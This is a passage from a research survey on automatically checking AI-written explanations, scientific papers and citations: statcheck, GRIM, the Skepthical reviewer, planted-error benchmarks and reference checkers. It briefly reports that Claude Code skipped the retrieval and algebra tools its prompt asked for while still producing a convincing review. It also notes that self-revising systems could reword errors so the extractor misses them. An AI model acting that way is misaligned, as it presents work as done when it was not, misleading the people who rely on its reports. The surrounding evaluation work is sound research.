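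The choice of extractor also changes the scores. The same 100 starting narratives had a rank accuracy between 84.7% and 92.2%, depending on the model that extracted the fields and the run. A difference of a few points between two systems may therefore mean little if they were scored with different extractors.

One remedy is to have all five models extract the fields and take a majority vote. This reduced the number of unfaithful narratives in Claude's basic system from 3 to 1, and in Llama's from 23 to 15. But voting only helps if most of the models are right. He and Martens examined 18 cases in which the vote went wrong. In 14 of them at least one model had the correct answer, and DeepSeek had it in 13. Most of DeepSeek's own systems did no better or did worse when the other four models could outvote it.

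Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tested their extractor, GPT-4o, in two ways. First, they shuffled the contributions among the features before a model wrote the narratives. The check flagged all 60 of these. Then they ran it on 60 narratives that members of their team had written by hand, and it flagged 8. Seven of those contained real mistakes or were too ambiguous to have a definite rank or sign, and one was a false alarm. (Both papers call a false alarm a "false negative", because they count a faithful narrative as the positive result.)

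The test with shuffled tables is easier than it looks because a shuffled table usually produces several errors, and the check has to detect only one. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the extractor would miss a single reversed sign. In the other test, the researchers assumed, without checking, that the 52 unflagged narratives were correct.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better evidence. They checked by hand the fields extracted from 100 narratives, whether or not the narratives had passed, and found that every field was correct for 94 of them. Their extractor was a Grok model, made by a different company from the models that wrote the narratives.

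He and Martens's main experiment lacks this independence. The same model writes, extracts and revises, and the extractor that guides the revisions also supplies the final score. Some of the improvement came from making the text easier to extract. For example, Claude changed the description of ball possession from "slightly" to "second most impactful", which probably helps human readers too. More worryingly, a revision could leave an error in place but word it so that the extractor misses it. The system would then record a success and stop. He and Martens read only the narratives that still failed, so they could find false alarms but not misses. A second extractor that took no part in the revisions, or a hand check of some narratives that passed, would give a more trustworthy score.

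### Making the contributions add up

Rank, sign and value don't capture how much each feature contributed. If a narrative includes the contributions, code can also check that they add up. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) call this test arithmetic closure and use it as part of a larger audit in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*.

They trained a small version of Google's Gemma model to estimate how much an advanced maths course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, and to explain the estimate. The training examples came from a statistical program, whose estimates they had split into parts. For one student, the parts were:

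| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect across students | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| Above-average maths score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Maths score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Residual | +0.0201 |
| **Estimated effect** | **+0.2150** |

The residual is the part of a prediction that the listed parts leave unexplained. SHAP has no residual, because its contributions always add up to the prediction. Pan and colleagues see this as a drawback, since SHAP can't show that part of an estimate is unexplained. In practice, narratives based on SHAP still omit some contributions. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, the top four features accounted for an average of 72% of the total size of the contributions, and the prompt didn't include the rest.

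The audit has four layers:

1. The parts must add up to the estimate, every listed feature must appear in the text with its value and contribution, and every number in the text must come from the list.
2. The features must be ones that really influenced the estimate.
3. The recommendation, to take the course or not, must match the one that follows from the original estimate.
4. The model must not recommend the course to students whom it would harm.

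On 1,834 new students, 98.8% of Gemma's explanations passed every text check, and the parts added up in 99.7%. But for new students, Gemma writes both the list of parts and the explanation, so the text checks show only that the two agree, not that the contributions are correct. The closure check can also miss a wrong contribution if the residual offsets it. If Gemma wrote +0.0463 for the private school instead of −0.0463, it could change the residual to −0.0725 and the total would still be 0.2150. The explanation for the student above also omits the residual, so a reader who adds up its numbers gets 0.1949 instead of 0.2150.

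The second layer is meant to catch explanations that pass the text checks but cite the wrong features. Pan and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew which features mattered. When the statistical program had to estimate the effects from noisy data, 99.8% of Gemma's explanations passed the text checks, but on average about 26% of the features they cited had no real influence on the effect. Most of these errors came from the statistical program, and Gemma had learned to repeat them.

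### When the table is wrong

A narrative can match the attribution table perfectly in rank, sign and value and still misdescribe the program, because the table itself may be wrong. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another method for estimating contributions, on the same credit program. Eight features were in both methods' top ten, but the order differed, and LIME's top feature ranked only eleventh in SHAP. A narrative with 100% rank accuracy for one table would therefore score badly against the other.

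Even a correct table can leave out what an applicant would want to know. The credit program relied heavily on a loan grade that already reflected past defaults, so past defaults themselves had almost no contribution. A narrative that never mentioned them would be faithful to the table, but it would hide part of the reason for a refusal. (Refusals based on a written rule raise different problems, which come up later.)

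The alternative is to test the explanation on the program itself. If going out supposedly lowered a student's chances, code can change that feature, run the program again and check whether the prediction rises. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for each doubtful claim in a draft and removes claims that fail. They tried it on programs that play Crafter, a survival game. To score an explanation, a language model used it to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, and code ran the program to check the predictions. With the tests, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative method. When the model reflected on its draft without running any tests, 18% were right, although the text was just as fluent.

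The benefit was much less clear on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model with no information about the program's inner workings scored 74% on these, compared with 70% for the system with tests, apparently because general knowledge was enough to guess most of the answers. Testing claims this way also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the same system without tests. It also requires access to the program, while a comparison with the table requires only the table and the text.

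## Planted errors in real papers: recomputation, retrieval and model reading compared

The checks described so far compare a text with something outside it, such as a database, a company filing or an attribution table. Someone checking a research paper often has only the paper. But its numbers constrain one another, and psychology researchers were using programs to check whether such numbers were consistent years before language models could review a paper.

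### Two older code checks: statcheck and GRIM

Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed form, such as t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The 2.0 is the test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what we would expect if there were no effect. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and researchers by convention call a result significant when p is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can recompute it.

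The program statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for test results reported in American Psychological Association style, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. Suppose a paper reports t = 2.0 and p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the unrounded t could be as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

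Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read tests in 16,695 articles, and 49.6% of these contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test. In 12.9% of those 16,695 articles, a mismatch changed whether a result was significant. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent, but the median article contained 11 p-values.

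Some of these flags are false alarms. A researcher who runs ten tests has ten chances of a fluke, and may multiply each p-value by ten to compensate. statcheck doesn't recognise such corrections, so it flags the result. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. It flagged 56 p-values, of which 11 had been properly corrected. Another 11 were printed as "p = .000", which the human checkers had accepted. statcheck counts this as an error because a probability can't be exactly zero. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) objects to publishing the program's verdicts on named articles because of such false alarms. The manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, acknowledges that false alarms also occur when researchers predict the direction of an effect and find the opposite.

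The program also misses many results. In the 49 articles, it read only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted, mainly because the others were in tables or had another figure between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, found that a semicolon in place of a comma is enough to hide a result. He also gave the program 52 made-up tests, one for each upper-case and lower-case letter, and it mistook 43 of them for chi-square tests, a common type of statistical test.

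Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts statcheck's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, while Böschen cites a reanalysis that found a detection rate of 52%. The two figures are compatible because about 90% of p-values are consistent, so statcheck can miss many errors and still have high overall accuracy.

Despite its gaps, the program seems useful to journals that know what it can read. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that adopted it with two similar ones that didn't, over more than 7,000 articles, and found that adoption was related to a steep decline in inconsistencies.

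The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 28 people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must also be a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can produce 5.19.

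If N people gave whole-number answers and the paper reports the mean M to two decimals, there must be a whole number between (M − 0.005) × N and (M + 0.005) × N. This interval is N/100 wide, so a mean that is wrong at random has roughly a 28% chance of passing the check with 28 people and a 75% chance with 75. With 100 or more people, every mean passes.

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, looked at 260 psychology articles and could test 71. In 36 of these, at least one mean appeared impossible. They requested the data for the 21 most worrying articles and received the data, or enough details to check, for nine, all of which contained real reporting errors. In several, the mean was right but the sample size was wrong, for example because the researchers had excluded participants without adjusting the count. In another, a spreadsheet formula had averaged the wrong cells.

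Brown and Heathers also raised one false alarm, over a score that was an average of several questions. Such a score can fall between whole numbers, so the calculation has to use N times the number of questions. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a published dispute over this mistake. It also warns against testing ages, which researchers may have recorded in fractions of a year, and against guessing how many decimal places a mean was reported to. For example, whole-number scores from 16 people can have a mean that rounds to 3.4, but not one that rounds to 3.40.

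### How Skepthical checks a paper

statcheck and GRIM each test one kind of number. Skepthical, the reviewing system that Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues built, combines models with code to look for errors of any kind. It has separate modules for numbers, mathematics and citations, and a fourth for everything else.

The numerics module is the one with two independent extractors, mentioned earlier. In full, it works as follows:

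1. Two models from different companies read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each one they choose from eleven kinds of check, such as a table total, a ratio or agreement between the abstract and the body. They also copy out the number and at least eight consecutive words around it.
2. Code keeps a statement only if the passage, the number and the kind of check are the same on both lists.
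3. A third model receives the passage and the kind of check but not the number, and has to report which number is printed there. Code drops the statement if the answer differs.
4. A fixed Python function does the arithmetic.

One astrophysics paper reported a 200-fold speedup, "from about 13 hours to 4 minutes". Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so the sentence passes a recomputation check. If someone changes the 4 to a 6, the times give only a 130-fold speedup and the sentence fails.

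Steps 1 to 3 protect against a model that misreads or invents a number, but they do not help when one of the two models leaves out a statement. Another model therefore reads the whole paper for errors that the first two missed, and the system marks that model's findings as unverified by code.

In the mathematics module, one model extracts the important equations and writes code to test them. Another compares the code with the paper and compares standard formulas with their usual form. Algebra software then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, and a separate program checks the units.

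The citations module picks one factual statement for every ten thousand characters of text, up to ten, and later adds up to three more that look suspicious. For each statement, it downloads the cited paper from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. A model then judges, from that paper alone, whether it supports the statement.

### 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in real papers so that they could count how many a reviewer missed. They used 15 astrophysics papers from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from 15 July 2026, all too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, each with one error of every type. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors rather than 360.

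Language models proposed the changes. A program accepted a change only if the passage occurred exactly once, the references stayed intact and the paper still compiled. The errors came in three severities, as these examples from the astrophysics papers show:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited 14.3% becomes 16.5% | An observational study becomes a simulation | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
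| Numerics | 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | 4 minutes becomes 6 minutes | 40% and "the remaining 75%" |
| Mathematics | A plus becomes a minus in a minor term | A sum becomes a product | A new term has the wrong units |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | "Expanding" becomes "contracting" | The abstract contradicts the results |

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were single models without tools: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with two prompts. The free-form prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The structured prompt contained Skepthical's instructions, which run to almost 6,000 words. Two more were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with each prompt. It ran on the same Claude model but could also run programs, use the algebra software and fetch papers from arXiv. The other four were a free online reviewer from Stanford, Skepthical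 itself, and two small open models, which found almost nothing.

Three model judges then decided by majority whether each review had identified each error. These are the percentages found by the main systems, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning:

| System | Citations | Numerics | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
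| Claude Code, structured | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5, structured | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5, free-form | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Code, free-form | 8.9 / 15.6 | 42.2 / 42.2 | 19.0 / 24.4 | 44.4 / 55.6 | 28.8 / 34.4 |

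Each error type has at most 45 examples per field, so the uncertainty on a single cell is often 10 to 15 percentage points either way. The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the free-form prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11.9%.

Severity made less difference than one might expect. The systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones in every category, but among general errors, those of middle severity were the hardest to find. A typo is easier to spot than a mention of preliminary checks that appear nowhere else in the paper.

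### Does running code find more wrong numbers?

Claude Code with the structured prompt found 41 of the 45 errors in the astrophysics numbers, and Skepthical found 36 (80%). The best single models also found about 80% after reading the paper once, without running code, so Skepthical's elaborate procedure did no better than they did.

When Claude traced Skepthical's 36 findings to its modules, it attributed 27 to the numerics module. That module missed the other nine because it never selected those statements for checking. Claude Code could test anything that looked odd. With the structured prompt, it scored 12 percentage points higher on numerics and 16 higher on mathematics than the same model without tools. But it wrote only 21 scripts of more than one line for the 60 astrophysics copies, so it must have found many of the errors by reading.

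A shorter prompt shows how little of the lead depends on code. It has 471 words and simply lists the four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. These are the results for astrophysics, where "false flags" means the share of complaints about clean copies that were clearly wrong:

| System | Prompt | Numerical errors found | False flags (all types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Free-form | 55.8% | 1.0% |
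| | Short list | 86.7% | 19.3% |
| | Structured | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Free-form | 80.0% | 8.7% |
| | Short list | 88.9% | 17.1% |
| | Structured | 79.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Code | Free-form | 42.2% | 7.4% |
| | Short list | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| | Structured | 91.1% | 3.5% |

With the short list, GPT-5.5 found 40 of the 45 numerical errors, one fewer than Claude Code's best result. It also found 68.9% of all the astrophysics errors, close to Skepthical's 70.6%. But about one in six of its flags on clean papers was wrong. Claude Code with the structured prompt also found 40 numerical errors, with far fewer false flags.

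Recomputation also makes a flagged error easier to check, an advantage that detection rates don't measure. When Skepthical flags a ratio, a user can inspect the calculation and run it again, rather than having to redo the arithmetic as they would if a single model had flagged it. That may justify some of the extra expense and time. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the structured prompt cost about $0.55 and took about two minutes.

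### Why retrieval helped in only one field

Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, slightly fewer than the best of the others. Skepthical's rate was similar in both fields, but the single models with the structured prompt averaged 16.7% in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning.

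One reason is that more of the machine-learning errors were easy to catch from general knowledge. Claude put 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors in this group, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. A reader who knows the field can tell that a famous method is attributed to the wrong article without looking it up, but hardly anyone remembers a percentage well enough to notice that it was changed.

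This explains only about a quarter of the improvement. With the same mix of errors as in astrophysics, the single models would still have found 39.6% of the errors in machine learning. They also did better on errors that should be detectable only with the cited paper, apparently because they had learned more of the machine-learning literature in training. Retrieval is therefore most useful in fields the model knows poorly, though a user may not be able to tell in advance which those are.

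Claude Code also had access to arXiv, and its structured prompt contained the instructions for checking citations. But Zubeldia and colleagues went through the records of the astrophysics runs and found that it never fetched a cited paper. It never used the algebra software either, although the prompt encouraged it to. With the free-form prompt, it wrote no scripts and just read the paper and replied. It found fewer errors this way than the same model without tools.

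The records don't include a reason, but this may have happened because a model can write a complete and convincing referee report without opening any of the references, and nothing in Claude Code's set-up prevented that. In Skepthical, the surrounding program downloads the cited paper and attaches it to the question, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to retrieve it.

Forced retrieval still found fewer than half of the errors. The module checks at most thirteen statements per paper, and its main failure was again that it hadn't selected the altered one. Nor did all of Skepthical's success on citations come from retrieval. Only 11 of the 21 errors it found in astrophysics appeared in the citation module's section. The other ten appeared elsewhere in the review, which draws on models from three companies. The 20-point lead over Claude Code therefore probably overstates what retrieval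 alone contributed. A fairer test would run Skepthical twice, with and without the downloads. (Later sections cover tools that check whether a reference exists and whether it supports a sentence.)

### Counting false alarms

The study's false-positive rate is the share of a system's flags on clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false. This is roughly 1 minus precision, and it differs from the false-positive rate defined earlier, which would require counting all the correct statements in a paper.

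On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the free-form prompt, 12 of them false. With the structured prompt it raised 69, of which 9 were false. The number of false flags fell by a quarter, but the share of flags that were false rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the total fell by nearly half.

Skepthical did well by this measure, with 3 false flags out of 106 in astrophysics and 4 out of 99 in machine learning. Most other systems stayed below 10%. These figures make all the systems look slightly better than they are, because a model first removed the reviewers' tentative complaints, and flags that the adjudicators found ambiguous didn't count as false.

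Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general flags. Mathematical flags made up half of all false alarms in both fields.

But Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags. If it misread an equation while reviewing a paper, it could misread it again when judging and confirm its own false alarm. It could also reject a correct objection from another system. Zubeldia and colleagues did not have people check any of these verdicts, so nobody knows how often it made either mistake. The high error rate for mathematics may be partly due to the module's mistakes.

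Three models judged the general flags, and their verdicts were only moderately correlated (between 0.32 and 0.58). The correlation was at least 0.90 when judges had to decide whether a review had found a planted error. That task is much easier because the judges already know the error and only have to check whether the review mentions it.

One of the researchers also assessed the detections for one astrophysics paper by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with 127 of the 132. In the other five cases, the judges had counted an error as detected when the researcher thought the system had missed it. The published detection rates may therefore be slightly too high, but one paper is too few to estimate by how much. The judges did not favour reviewers from their own company.

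### Planted and natural errors

A planted error usually leaves evidence behind. When the planting model changed "14 dwarf galaxies" to "140" in an abstract, the body of the paper still listed 14. Someone who had really miscounted the galaxies would probably have printed the same wrong number everywhere, so comparing the abstract with the body would have found nothing. The spreadsheet error that GRIM exposed was of this kind. For numbers at least, the detection rates are probably a better measure of how well the checks catch typing errors than of how well they catch mistakes in the research.

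Missing information is harder still to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71, and the worst, a commercial AI reviewer, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

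Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that found more errors generally wrote more comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers in its best run. An author would have had to work through about 50 comments per paper to find seven planted errors, although some of the other comments may also have been right.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted a single flaw of method or statistics in each of 200 articles from leading journals. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. They also recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, all of which had passed human review. Finding the planted flaws took knowledge of the field, which may be why the rates are lower. Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted logical contradictions because they leave no doubt about the right answer. That makes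 scoring easier, but it excludes flaws such as a missing control group, which don't contradict anything in the paper.

The mix of severities is artificial too. Zubeldia and colleagues planted equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors. Some evidence on natural errors comes from Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), in which the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports on counterexamples to statements in mathematics papers on arXiv:

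| Most serious finding | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording that is literally wrong but clear in intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Serious errors were rare in both periods, so a reviewer's overall score on a benchmark with many blatant errors could be a poor guide to how well it works on real papers. The table can't include errors that the search missed.

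Gehrunger says many of his colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may help explain the drop after August. If that is the cause, the errors left in new papers will increasingly be ones that models miss, and a reviewer built on similar models will find fewer of them than its score on planted errors suggests.

The scores also go out of date quickly. The study used the 21 April 2026 version of Skepthical, and the companies have released newer models since. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. Litvak's results are a reason not to assume that every new version does better. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 of his 100 errors in March and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 in June, though he cautions that differences of a few errors mean little in a sample this small.

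## Whether a cited work exists: reference checkers and conference screening

Skepthical's citation check works only if there is a paper to download. But language models also invent references, complete with authors, a journal and page numbers, and researchers have published many of them without noticing. A program can search large public catalogues for a cited work, but a failed search doesn't prove that the work doesn't exist, because searches can fail for many other reasons.

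### How common invented references are

In May 2026, researchers published two audits of about 2.5 million papers each. The first, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references from papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (medicine). The researchers searched for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of research papers, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. A second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar found some of the rest.

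The references that remained include obscure but real works, so Zhao and colleagues didn't call any single one invented. They compared the unmatched share with its fairly stable level before language models came into wide use, and treated the excess as invented references. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

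The second audit is a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who checked only PubMed Central papers and only the 97.1 million references that came with an identifier, such as a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code registered for a work). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the team counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier's record didn't match the citation and the title was missing from the major databases. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

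Topaz began the project after a chatbot put a false reference in one of his own commentaries. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor queried it. He told Lin (林, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the hardest technical problem was false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of them across 97 million references. His team used a language model to screen the candidates and independent people to check the results, and he puts the system's accuracy at 91%. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated precision but not the detection rate. The 91% therefore presumably means that about one flag in eleven was wrong, and we don't know how many invented references the system missed.

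The two audits differ widely on PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found across more than three years. Topaz's *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum because it excludes references without identifiers and requires two separate signs of fabrication. Zhao's larger estimate depends on the assumption that only language models raised the share of unmatched references after 2022.

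GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, looked for individual cases instead. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their tool flagged citations it couldn't find online, and a person checked each flag. They published a list of 100 invented citations, but give the number of papers containing them as 51 in one place and 53 in another. At least three expert reviewers had read each of these papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, uses the figure of 53. He sorted the list by hand and classed 66 citations as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. One of the others gives its author as "Firstname Lastname".

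### How a checker looks for a work

One citation on GPTZero's list has the title of a real paper about WebVoyager, a program that browses the web. But it names the authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, and its arXiv identifier belongs to a different article. A typical checker would deal with it as follows:

1. It parses the entry, splitting it into title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
2. It resolves the identifier, meaning that it looks up which work the identifier belongs to. Here it finds the wrong article.
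3. It searches for the title in several databases, such as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref, which holds the records for many DOIs.
4. It compares the cited title with the titles it finds, allowing for small differences. The real WebVoyager paper matches.
5. It compares the other fields. Neither author matches.
6. It decides whether the work exists as cited, exists with different details or can't be found, or it abstains.

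Parsing causes many of the errors that reference checkers make. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be matched to a real work. He withdrew that finding in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that his program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, and had copied text beyond the end of many DOIs. The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. Of the 939 citations it had called phantoms, İlter could trace 731 to a reference in the authors' source files, and none of those was invented. When he repeated the audit from the source files, he found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers that the first program had failed to read.

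An identifier that doesn't resolve is useful evidence against a reference, but many references have no identifier, and a working one proves little. İlter found a citation with the correct arXiv identifier for the paper "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A checker that only tests whether the identifier resolves would accept it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), by the team behind the *Lancet* letter, describes references that pair invented titles and authors with the identifiers of unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

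The database search fails when the work isn't in the database or the database doesn't respond. İlter had to confirm 19 real works by hand because the indexes he searched didn't list them. Databases also limit how many requests a program can send, and a poorly designed checker may treat a refused request as proof that the work doesn't exist. İlter's second audit records such cases as "not checked".

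To compare titles, many checkers count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − changes / length of the longer title)

"Deep leaning" is one letter short of "Deep learning", which has 13 characters including the space, so the two titles are 92% similar. İlter used a threshold of 85%, which correctly accepts this typo. But the threshold also accepts "Supervised learning" as a match for "Unsupervised learning", because the titles are 90% similar even though the subjects are different. İlter therefore also required every important word in the cited title to closely match a word in the real one.

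Authors are often a better clue than titles. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker on GPTZero's 100 citations. It scores the title, authors and venue from 0 to 100 and combines the scores:

total = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The checker labels a citation "verified" if its total score is 80 or more, "partial" if it is 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it is lower. It labeled 66 of the citations likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The partial citations averaged 93.6 for title but only 8.1 for authors, so a checker that looked only at titles would have accepted most of them.

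The formula handles missing fields poorly. A citation whose title matches perfectly but whose authors don't match scores at most 75, which counts as "partial". But if the parser fails to extract the authors, the checker uses the title score in place of the author score. If the venue also matches or is missing, the same citation scores 100 and passes as verified. The parser found no authors in 22 of the 100 citations. The test included no real references, so it didn't measure how many of those the checker would flag.

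Comparing authors automatically isn't enough either. Nine of the 13 invented references İlter found were "chimeric", meaning they combined parts of real works with invented details. His automatic author comparison flagged only two of those nine. His first automatic pass put 49 references in the categories for suspected inventions, but only five of them were invented. He found the other eight by also reviewing the 277 partial matches.

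### HALLMARK: comparing the checkers

Many developers have released reference checkers without testing them on the same data. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), published in July 2026 and later revised, provides a common test with 2,526 entries. Of these, 1,036 are real references, and each of the rest contains one of 14 types of error. The easy types include DOIs that don't exist and placeholder authors. Harder ones include a real paper listed with another paper's authors, or a title that differs from a real one by a word or two. Most of the errors were created for the test, but 108 entries are invented references that earlier audits found.

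These results come from the largest public part of the test, which has 1,119 entries. The false-positive rate is again the share of real references that a checker wrongly flags.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
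| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Fixed rules alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Fixed rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Identifier lookup misses most errors because it tests only whether the DOI resolves. It can't catch a reference that gives a real DOI but the wrong authors, or an invented reference without a DOI.

Claude Opus 4.7 did very well for a model that couldn't look anything up, but it may well have seen most of the real entries in training, since they are papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Memory is less reliable for newer work. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on real papers from 2024 and 2025, because it tended to flag whatever it didn't recognise. Opus 4.7's rate hardly changed, perhaps because its training data were more recent.

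The exact rates are also unstable. Kim and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 7.2% for Opus 4.7 in May and 15.4% on the same entries in September, probably because the service they used to access the model had changed. In a smaller experiment, rewording the instruction changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models stayed in roughly the same order.

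### Why lookups raised false alarms

GPT-5.1 flagged slightly more real references with database tools than without them, even though being able to look up papers it doesn't remember should reduce false alarms. The increase was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its false-positive rate was about 3.4 times as high when it could call the rule-based checker as a tool as when it relied on memory in the same round of tests.

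Kim and colleagues trace this to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. Every database is missing some real papers. Suppose three databases each lack 15% of real papers, independently of one another. The chance that at least one lacks a given paper is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, while the chance that all three lack it is 0.15³, or 0.3%. In this example, a checker that flags a reference after a single miss will raise over a hundred times as many false alarms as one that waits for all three. Real gaps overlap more than this, for example because several databases are slow to add new papers, but flagging after a single miss still produces far more false alarms.

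The two-stage system avoids the problem by limiting which entries the model checks. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater first labels each entry as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. The model then checks only the uncertain entries, with up to five lookups for each. The system flags any entry that neither stage can settle.

The 99.0% and 3.7% are probably better than bibtex-updater would do elsewhere, because Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark and some of the error categories mirror the program's own steps. They call the result an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. On a second part of the test, the false-positive rate was 5.8%, still far below the rates of the models with tools. The principle of not treating a single miss as proof doesn't depend on this program.

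### From detection rates to precision

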